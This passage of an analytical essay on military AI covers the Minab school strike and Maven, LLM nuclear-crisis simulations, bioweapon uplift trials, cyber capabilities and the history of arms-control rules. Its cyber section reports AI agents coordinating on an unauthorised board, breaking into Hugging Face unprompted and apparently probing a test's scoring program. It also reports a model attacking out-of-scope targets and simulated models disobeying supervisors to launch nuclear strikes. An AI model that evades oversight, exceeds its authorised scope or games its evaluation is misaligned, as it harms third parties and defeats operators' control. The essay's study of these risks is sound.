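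Such mistakes can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map. People suspected AI was involved at Minab largely because the press had reported that Maven, with Claude's help, was suggesting targets in the war. Officials said early on that an AI error was unlikely, and no public evidence shows that a program mistook the school for a base or chose it without human approval.

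AI may still have contributed indirectly. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it once took, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

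*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports a different account, which three people gave to CNN. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did display repeated warnings to check old intelligence, and that officers ignored them for "expediency". If that platform was Maven, the two accounts conflict, because staff could not have been relying on the software to flag problems while ignoring its warnings. But the accounts may describe different programs or different staff.

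There was also less human checking than usual. Hegseth had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Their job included looking for civilians near targets, but none of them reviewed the school. Nobody knows whether a review would have saved it. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. If so, similar software might have prevented the strike.

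Legal assessments of the strike differ mainly over what the planners knew. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that the failure to verify it "went beyond mere negligence" (quoted in The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War*). The White House and State Department rejected the report (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The lawyer Gabor Rona thinks the mission could have argued its case more convincingly (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026). Before the mission reported, Just Security thought the planners had probably broken the duty of precaution. But it doubted that a mistake caused by old data would count as a war crime, which normally requires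 intent, and suggested that a court martial for dereliction of duty was more realistic.

Pentagon officials intended to withhold their own report on the Minab school strike until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had still not explained the strike by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). Sparrow feared that nobody would be answerable for what an autonomous weapon did, but nobody had publicly answered for the Minab strike after nine months, even though people were involved at every stage. A treaty limited to weapons that attack without human approval would not have applied to this strike or to Lavender.

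### What would settle it

The obvious test is to compare civilian deaths per strike with and without AI, but no army appears to have published such a comparison. A crude one could mislead, because AI may also increase the number of strikes. Suppose that 100 strikes planned without AI kill two civilians each. If AI halves that rate but lets the army carry out 300 strikes, total deaths rise from 200 to 300. The targets may also differ, since an army with a longer target list will strike people who are less important militarily and more often at home.

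In early 2024 Bloomberg reported the closest thing to a direct comparison between soldiers and AI. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Today's software is probably better. The figures also don't measure the skill that mattered at Minab, which was noticing that a building had changed its use.

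An army could test that skill without carrying out any strikes. It could give two groups of planners the same set of past target files, including some schools and clinics wrongly labelled as bases, and let only one group use the software. If that group caught more of the wrong labels in the same time, that would be evidence for Arkin's side. A third group should get more time but no software, because giving officers more time might be an alternative to giving them AI.

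Results from real wars would still be necessary, since planners behave differently when they know they are being tested. For each strike, an army would have to record whether software had proposed the target, how long people reviewed the proposal and whom the strike killed. Software could log the first two automatically, but establishing who was killed requires investigators, and the Pentagon has just dismissed or reassigned most of its specialists in civilian harm.

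## How could weaponised AI cause a catastrophe?

Most forecasts of a catastrophe from weaponised AI describe one of four routes: large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons, a crisis that escalates to nuclear war, a biological or chemical attack, or a cyberattack on services that keep people alive. Each route requires several steps, and good evidence for one step may be weak evidence for the next. If a route has four steps, and each has an even chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four happening is 1 in 16. The overall risk can therefore be fairly low even after a frightening demonstration of one step, though a 1 in 16 chance of mass death would still be alarming.

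### Killing without many killers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because they remove the need for large numbers of killers. In Rwanda in 1994, militias and civilians, many armed with machetes and clubs, murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days. The political scientist Scott Straus estimates that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part. Whoever organises such a massacre must persuade or force that many people to join in, and some may refuse. Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament in August 1991, and the coup they were meant to support collapsed. If weapons can find and attack people without pilots, the number of victims depends mainly on how many weapons someone can buy and launch.

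For this to happen, software must recognise people reliably, factories must make the weapons cheaply, and someone must bring them within range and get them past any defences. The war in Ukraine has shown that cheap production is possible. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, and basic models cost a few hundred dollars each. At $500 each, a million would cost $500 million, roughly the price of six F-35 fighter jets. Some drones in Ukraine already finish an attack without a pilot, though a person usually chooses the target or at least the area.

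Size and range are harder problems. Russell has said that a single shipping container could hold a million lethal drones. A 40-foot container has about 68 cubic metres of space, or 68 cubic centimetres per drone, slightly more than the volume of a hen's egg. The Black Hornet, one of the smallest military drones, weighs about 33 grams, flies for up to 25 minutes and carries only cameras. Britain paid about £20 million for 160 of an early version, or £125,000 each, including support. The cheap drones used in Ukraine are far bigger. A million of them would fill a few hundred containers, and most fly no more than 10 to 20 km. Moving that many would take an army, which could probably also bomb a city.

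Ukraine got round the problem of range in June 2025 by hiding 117 drones in lorries and driving them close to Russian air bases, where it hit bombers on the ground. President Zelensky said that the operation took more than 18 months to prepare and that each drone had its own pilot. Software that replaced the pilots would have let Ukraine launch more drones, but Ukraine would still have had to smuggle them close to the bases.

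Defenders would respond too. Jamming doesn't stop a drone that needs no radio link, but nets, guns, interceptor drones and closed doors can. Thousands of drones running the same software also share its flaws, so a trick that fools one may fool them all. Russell's supporters can reply that civilians have no nets or guns, and that a surprise attack would kill many of them before they got indoors. That reply is convincing for an attack that kills thousands. To kill hundreds of thousands, the drones would have to keep finding people who were hiding from them, and nobody has demonstrated anything like that.

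The danger is probably greatest where the attacker already controls the territory, as a government does when it turns on part of its own population. Such an attacker would have little trouble with range, smuggling or air defences, and would no longer need soldiers willing to shoot.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

AI could contribute to a nuclear war without controlling any nuclear weapons. A model might give leaders aggressive advice, or an AI warning system might falsely report an attack, and leaders with minutes to decide might believe it. AI would then have helped to cause the catastrophe, but this wouldn't be mass-harm use in the strict sense because the deaths would come from nuclear weapons.

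Researchers have studied the risk of bad advice by running language models through simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled eight invented nations. On each of 14 days, every nation picked from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. All five models showed sudden escalation that was hard to predict, and most escalated even in a scenario that began without a conflict, though nuclear strikes were rare. Rivera and colleagues warned that the wording of their instructions had probably influenced the results.

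Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have behaved similarly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in simulations and found that some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

The most alarming figures come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

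At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the remaining game, two copies of GPT-5.2 faced each other for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear posturing. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule that simulated accidents replaced its choice with a more violent one. No model ever chose any of the eight possible actions that involved some kind of concession.

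Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other two models but won 75% of those with a time limit, and it used nuclear weapons in every one of them. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it safe. Payne points out that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure alone may not have caused the change.

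### Why a game may not predict a government

These games had winners and losers, so a model that made concessions weakened its position in a contest it had to win. Some instructions also encouraged players to be bold, for example by telling a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A real leader has advisers, allies and a family to lose, and can often wait.

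*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different design and found far less nuclear use than Payne did. The team, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 short scenarios and varied which real country was making the decision. They asked eight models to choose from a fixed list of actions and repeated each question five times per model, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though they chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22% of answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, whereas its predecessor, Sonnet 4, had used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games in Payne's study.

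Part of this gap comes from the length of the games. Payne's lasted about 16 turns on average and both sides moved on each turn, so a typical game had 32 chances for a nuclear strike. If each choice carried a 2% chance of one, independently of the others, the share of games with at least one strike would be

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%.

A model that rarely recommends a nuclear strike in a single answer could therefore still be dangerous over a long crisis. But repetition doesn't explain the whole difference, because 48% is only about half of 95%, and repetition can't raise Claude's rate from 0% to 86%. The rest must come from the models, the scenarios or the way each move in a game provokes the next.

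The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, a model sometimes recommended a nuclear threat or strike and sometimes something milder. The models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. The difference may partly reflect the countries' real policies. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, and experts might disagree with one another just as much. But they cite a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China.

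These experiments are decent evidence that a general-purpose language model would be an unreliable adviser in a nuclear crisis, but they provide little evidence of how often a government would take its advice, because no government took part.

### AI in nuclear command

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for similar human control. But the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the draft, which passed in committee by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

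Even if every state keeps its promise, AI can still influence what the person in control sees. Accounts differ on how far this has gone. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence and office work. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that AI is already entering the systems that predict a launch and select targets to attack to prevent one. The Pentagon also plans to connect nuclear command to a wider network in which AI helps to sort incoming information, so AI meant for conventional war could indirectly influence nuclear decisions.

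AI might also make nuclear war less likely. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to tell missiles from other objects by their speed, shape and altitude. AI could also detect faulty sensors, which matters because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Agahi fears that officers will rely on such systems too much, and she cites the strike on the school in Minab as a warning, although AI's part in it is unproven.

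A calculation shows how over-reliance could arise. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and the warning system detects every attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Then only about 1% of alarms are real. If AI makes false alarms 100 times rarer, about half of alarms are real. A careful officer should still hesitate at those odds, but an officer who has never seen a false alarm may act without hesitating.

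However, the better system would make accidental war more likely only if officers became more than 100 times as likely to act on a false alarm. That is impossible if they would have acted on more than one in 100 of the old system's false alarms. So on these numbers the improvement is probably worth having. If AI only halved the number of false alarms, a fairly small increase in officers' trust would cancel the benefit.

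Better information from AI could be dangerous even when it is correct and nothing malfunctions. Nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines so that they can retaliate even if they lose all their other nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials discuss whether AI could one day make the oceans transparent, leaving submarines nowhere to hide. A country that expected its rival to find and sink its submarines would have a reason to fire first. This would require an ability to track submarines that no country has publicly shown.

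### From a computer design to a biological or chemical weapon

Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, use AI to look for new drugs and normally set their software to avoid toxic molecules. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, they set it to look for toxic ones instead. They reported in 2022 that in less than six hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX and others that the software predicted would be even more poisonous, though the company made none of them.

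The experiment showed that AI can design candidates quickly, but a shortage of designs has never been the main obstacle. Chemists have known about nerve agents since the 1930s, and Aum Shinrikyo killed far fewer people than it intended with one of them. New molecules are a better reason for concern, because they might be missing from the lists that regulators and detectors rely on. But someone would still have to make them, and nobody knows whether the predictions were right.

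Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that the real barrier to making these weapons is hands-on skill. She interviewed scientists from the former Soviet and American programmes and found that much of what they knew was not written down. They had learned it from colleagues and through long practice, and a programme could lose it when a team broke up. Even well-funded states had trouble repeating at one site what had worked at another. A secret group would have even more trouble, because it can't ask outsiders for help without risking exposure. If she is right, even a model that answers written questions perfectly might be very little help in making a weapon.

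### A trial with beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best language models then available, with the models' safety filters switched off.

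Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that people learn this work by watching and doing. Over the weeks, the people with models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

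The result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% would succeed without models and 40% with them. They later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. There were also signs of a modest benefit. Of those with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of those without. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step.

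When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The added risk also depends on how many groups could succeed without AI. If one in a thousand could, a 1.4-fold increase would raise that to 1.4 in a thousand. AI might also persuade more groups to try, which a trial with paid volunteers can't measure.

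The trial may have overstated what beginners could do in reality, since the researchers supplied a laboratory and materials and let people attempt some steps separately. It may also understate what AI can do now, because the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst case. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so for newer systems we depend largely on what their developers say.

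In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The finding about uplift is compatible with the trial, because a well-resourced organisation already has much of the skill that a beginner lacks. Trained scientists working for a government or a rich group may therefore be a greater concern than the lone amateurs described in most public warnings. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and outsiders can't repeat most of its tests.

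### Attacks on computer networks

A cyberattack can cause mass deaths only through something physical, such as electricity, water or medical care. The attacker has to break into a network, reach the machines that matter, damage them and keep them out of service long enough for people to die.

There is strong evidence that AI can break into networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Criminals and spies have also used AI agents in real break-ins, if Anthropic's accounts of GTG-1002 and similar cases are right. In September OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical",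 the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, and that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

The institute warned that its simulated network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The gap between breaking into a network and killing people is bigger still. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military intelligence released in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide but caused no known mass deaths. A ransomware attack on a London blood-testing company in 2024 contributed to the death of one patient.

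The strongest argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is that agents could attack hundreds of utilities at once, and there are not enough engineers to restore them all by hand. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first, which should work well for a software company that can fix its product in days but less well for a water plant with 20-year-old equipment. No one has shown that AI can cause long, simultaneous failures of essential services, and even armed forces with large hacking units have not caused them.

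### An attack nobody ordered

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation* in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked rather than stealing the answers.

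No person chose this target or wanted the attack, so the incident is mainly evidence about loss of control. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, calls a nuclear weapon "an instrument rather than an agent" because it can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. He fears that superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, could do all three. The agents in July were far from superintelligent, but they were already more than instruments because they pursued an aim that their operators had not given them.

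The incident is still relevant to weaponisation because Hugging Face was a working company, which weakens the objection that AI can break into only undefended test networks. Agents that can attack such a company without being asked could presumably also do so on someone's orders.

An agent that chooses its own targets is a poor weapon, though, because its user can't rely on it. In September the AI Security Institute ran simulated tests of a version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, it attacked targets outside the exercise through their software suppliers without being asked, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

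Armies might refuse to use such an unreliable agent. If one did use it in a crisis, the agent might enter a network its operators meant to avoid, such as a rival's nuclear communications. The rival could not know that this was a mistake. Payne built the same problem into his games, where only the side that had an accident knew it was one.

### Which route has the best evidence?

This table ranks the routes by how well the evidence supports AI's part in them.

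| Rank | Route | Shown capability | Recorded use | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyberattack | Agents capture a simulated company network | Espionage and extortion, on Anthropic's account | Long failures of essential services that kill many people |
| 2 | Cheap autonomous weapons | Drones finish an attack without a pilot | Strikes in Ukraine, usually with a person choosing the target or area | Thousands of drones hunting people without pilots |
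| 3 | Biological and chemical weapons | Toxic molecules designed on a computer; modest and uncertain help for beginners | None known | Making and spreading a weapon that would have been out of reach without AI |
| 4 | Escalation to nuclear war | Language models choose nuclear strikes in games | None known | Leaders acting on bad advice or a false alarm |

Biological weapons rank slightly above escalation because Hong and colleagues measured what people achieved with AI, while the crisis simulations measured only what the models did. Someone who trusts neither kind of study could reasonably rank the two risks equally.

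Ranking the routes by how many people they could kill would nearly reverse the order. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill many millions, while the cyberattacks on record have killed very few. Even a small change in the chance of nuclear war would therefore matter. If the chance is 0.5% a year, a war would kill 100 million people and AI raises the chance by a tenth, to 0.55%, then AI adds an average of 50,000 deaths a year. All three assumptions are guesses, and if AI instead lowered the chance by a tenth, by catching false alarms, it would save the same number of lives. Nobody yet has the evidence to say whether AI is more likely to raise the chance or lower it.

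## Does it help to make rules early?

Governments could write better rules for military AI if they knew how dangerous it would become, but by the time they know, the rules may come too late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet tell what harm it will do. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his warning that by the time they can see the harm, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". One of his examples was the car. In the 1900s a government could easily have altered its design or limited its use, but nobody foresaw the smog. A British royal commission thought the car's worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

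Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he wanted people to choose policies that they could correct as evidence came in. Legislatures make this harder because they work slowly, and a rule may take years to pass even after the harm is plain. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls law's inability to keep up with technical change the "pacing problem".

### What becomes hard to change

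According to *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009), a technology in civilian industry becomes hard to redirect once people have invested in it and built infrastructure, institutions and habits around it. In armed forces, the equivalents are chiefly budgets, doctrine, suppliers and exports.

A military technology becomes harder to restrict as budgets, careers and exports build up around it. Project Maven began with a small team in 2017. By May 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for the Maven platform to about $1.3 billion, and officials who have asked for that much money rarely say they could do without it. Doctrine, the way an army teaches its officers to fight, changes more slowly than a budget. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, so some officers' careers now depend on drones. Suppliers lobby for their products,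 and their customers come to rely on them. The Pentagon, for example, kept using Claude in the war with Iran after breaking with Anthropic. Countries also lose control of the weapons they export. Turkey has sold its Bayraktar TB2 drone to more than 30 countries, and accepting a rule now would not bring those drones back.

Some military uses of AI are much more established than others. Drones that finish an attack on their own and software that proposes targets already have budgets, suppliers and trained users. But no army is known to have thousands of pilotless drones that hunt people, or to have let AI decide on a nuclear launch, so rules on those two uses could still come early.

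### When does acting early pay?

Suppose an early rule costs 10 units in lost benefits, and unregulated weaponisation would do 60 units of harm. If the chance of that harm is *p* and the rule would prevent a share *e* of it, the rule pays when

60*ep* > 10, or *p* > 1/(6*e*).

A rule that prevents all the harm is therefore worth making when the chance of harm exceeds 1/6, and one that prevents half is worth making when the chance exceeds 1/3. A rule that prevents less than a sixth of the harm is not worth making even if the harm is certain.

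Two people can agree on both costs and on a 25% chance of harm, and still disagree about the rule. One supports it because they think it would work perfectly, while the other opposes it because they expect rivals to cheat, so that half the harm would happen anyway. Their disagreement is about enforcement, so arguing about how dangerous AI is would not resolve it.

People also dispute the size of the harm. Laplace's rule gave the next generation of AI a 4/7 chance of use in attacks, which exceeds both thresholds, and a 1/7 chance of mass-harm use, which exceeds neither. But mass killing would be far worse than an ordinary attack. If the harm were 600 units instead of 60, a rule that prevented half of it would be worth making at any chance above 1/30. Critics object that a large enough invented number can justify any rule. They are right that an estimate of 600 needs evidence, as does any other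 estimate, including 60.

So far the sum compares an early rule with no rule at all. Governments can also wait until they know whether the danger is real and then act. Suppose a late rule also costs 10 but prevents only a quarter of the harm, because armies already depend on the weapon. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is false and 55 if it is real (45 in harm and 10 for the rule). An early rule that prevents half the harm costs 10 in either case and leaves 30 units of harm if the danger is real. Acting early is then better when

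10 + 30*p* < 55*p*, or *p* > 2/5.

If a late rule would also prevent half the harm, waiting is at least as good, whatever the chance of harm. The case for early rules must therefore show that late rules work worse, not just that early ones work. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives a reason to expect this for AI. Some harms spread so quickly through connected systems that a well-informed response may come too late to stop them, while an earlier, poorly informed one might have worked. That is plausible for a cyberattack by copied agents, but less so for drones, which someone has to build.

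### Five attempts to act early

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping bombs from balloons or by similar methods. The American delegate William Crozier argued for the time limit because better airships might one day shorten battles. The law professor Sean Watts (2015) recounts in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* that a second conference renewed the ban in 1907. France, Germany, Japan and Russia had all joined the first ban but did not ratify the renewal, which is technically still in force. By then aeroplanes could fly. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya in 1911, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War.

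The United States proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, after the first use of nuclear weapons but while it was still the only country that had them. Under the plan, an international body would control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after inspections had begun. The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb in 1949. The Financial Times article *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* calls the American offer "unprecedented and noble" and urges governments to be as wise about AI. Soviet leaders saw a rival asking them to stop work on a weapon it had already built and would always know how to rebuild.

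The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It came late, after several countries had run large programmes for decades. The Geneva Protocol had banned the use of "bacteriological methods of warfare" in 1925, when few states had such weapons in useful numbers. But it defined no terms and allowed stockpiles, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate. Japan, which had signed the protocol without ratifying it, used germ weapons in China.

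The 1972 convention extended the ban to stockpiles but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union breached it by expanding a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992. The political scientist Robert Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, still thinks the convention has done a lot of good, because scientists can't openly admit to working on germ weapons and, when he wrote, Syria was the only state that had recently claimed to possess any. Trager concedes that nobody can know how many would exist without the treaty, but a weapon that a government must hide is harder to test, train with or use as a threat.

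In a 1977 convention, governments agreed not to manipulate the weather or other natural processes as a weapon if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. Between 1967 and 1972 the United States had flown more than 2,600 cloud-seeding missions over Indochina, hoping that heavier rain would wash out North Vietnam's supply routes. It was never clear how well this worked. No state appears to have lodged a formal complaint under the convention, but it has been easy to keep because nobody can steer a hurricane and smaller effects remain legal.

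The ban on blinding lasers, which governments added to the CCW in 1995, is the clearest early success. Leins (2020), in *Disarmament*, describes it as the prominent exception to a history of banning weapons only years after their first use. Campaigners had worked on the ban for more than two decades. Other states rejected a Swedish proposal at the original CCW talks, and the United States resisted until 1995, when its army had at least ten laser systems in development. Experts convened by the Red Cross had described how a laser can boil the water in the tissues of the eye. Negotiators limited the ban to lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep the ones that measure distances and guide bombs. Twenty years later, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2015) wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no state had ever used a permanently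 blinding laser in war.

| Rule | Timing | Military value | Public disgust | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Before serious use | Low, then rising fast | Weak | No |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Before any rival had the bomb | Very high | Strong | Never adopted |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | After decades of programmes | Doubtful | Strong | Mostly, with one huge breach |
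| Environmental modification, 1977 | After minor use | Doubtful | Moderate | Apparently |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Before use | Low | Strong | Yes, as of 2015 |

### Earliness, low value or disgust?

Watts thinks a weapon's effectiveness matters most. He finds that states have rarely given up a weapon that works well, especially one that lets them attack enemies they couldn't reach before. Aircraft and submarines did this, and attempts to ban them failed. Trager writes more bluntly that arms control "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful".

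Disgust alone isn't enough to get a weapon banned, but it seems to help when armies can do without the weapon. Burns from napalm are among the worst injuries in war, but the CCW restricts incendiary weapons only near civilians, because armies value them for attacking bunkers and caves. Nuclear weapons horrify people more than lasers do, and the states that have them still refuse to give them up. Watts notes that states readily ban weapons that defeat ordinary medical care, such as those that leave fragments X-rays can't detect. Blinding lasers fit this pattern, because no surgeon can repair an eye that a laser has destroyed.

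Early rules have a mixed record. Governments accepted early limits on bombing, gas and germ weapons but resisted them on submarines and nuclear weapons. Several of the accepted limits later failed in war. Acting early may therefore make a rule easier to agree on without making it easier to keep, because a government gives up little by renouncing a weapon that doesn't work yet and may want it once it works.

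So low military value fits the five cases best, but there are two reasons for caution. Historians judge value in hindsight and may call a weapon useless partly because states gave it up. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each kept tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, which suggests they did not think them nearly worthless. An early rule may also keep a weapon's value low, because few engineers improve a weapon that nobody is allowed to use. Blinding lasers might be much more effective today if armies had spent another 30 years on them. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations.

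On any of these explanations, autonomous weapons look hard to ban. Crootof combined her list of traits that help a ban succeed with Watts's, making twelve in all, including an ineffective weapon, a clear and narrow rule, and detectable violations. She found that only one, the energy of campaigners, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) also thought that states were unlikely to accept specific new rules soon, partly because they were still unsure how effective the weapons would be. The war in Ukraine has since removed much of that uncertainty and made a ban less likely. In a longer article, *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) adds that armies already use autonomous weapons lawfully, so a ban on the whole class would no longer be pre-emptive.

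Human Rights Watch, which had proposed the laser ban as a model, replied to this kind of objection that the revolutionary nature of autonomous weapons makes a ban more necessary. That may be true, but it doesn't show that armies would accept a ban, and each army has more reason to refuse one if the weapon is revolutionary. In the sum above, such a weapon raises both the harm and the chance that the rule fails.

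In a 2021 article, the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier ones against landmines and blinding lasers. They concluded that campaigners had copied a strategy that did not suit autonomous weapons. An inspector can photograph and destroy a landmine, but autonomy is a function that a software update can add to an existing drone. According to IFSH's summary, *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, they think states can't ban autonomous weapons as a category and should instead require meaningful human control over the critical steps in choosing and attacking a target. Crootof also prefers regulation, because "states may be willing to regulate what they will not prohibit". *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* reaches the same view based on a 1996 protocol on landmines, arguing that the United States,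 China and Russia are more likely to obey limits on use than a ban.

### Do late rules fail?

Chemical weapons have had both an early rule and a late one, and the late one has worked better. In 1899, before any major army had such weapons in quantity, governments promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Gas still killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. A 1925 protocol banned its use again but let states keep stockpiles. States agreed to destroy their stocks and admit inspectors only in the convention of 1993, after Iraq had gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, although Syria had used chemical weapons even after joining the convention.

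The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons also came late, 23 years after Hiroshima. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today. The treaty is part of the reason, and American and Soviet protection also reduced many allies' need for their own bomb.

The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines has a weaker record. More than 160 countries joined, and many destroyed their stocks, although armies had used mines for generations. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, announced in 2025 that they would leave and have since left. Like the governments that dropped the balloon ban, they withdrew when they thought they might need the weapon.

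Late rules can therefore work once the powerful states have decided that they can do without the weapon or want to keep it from others, so the claim that late rules fail is too strong. But waiting allows harm in the meantime. Gas did great harm before rules took hold, and the harm could be unacceptable with a weapon whose first large use killed millions.

### What nuclear history can and cannot teach

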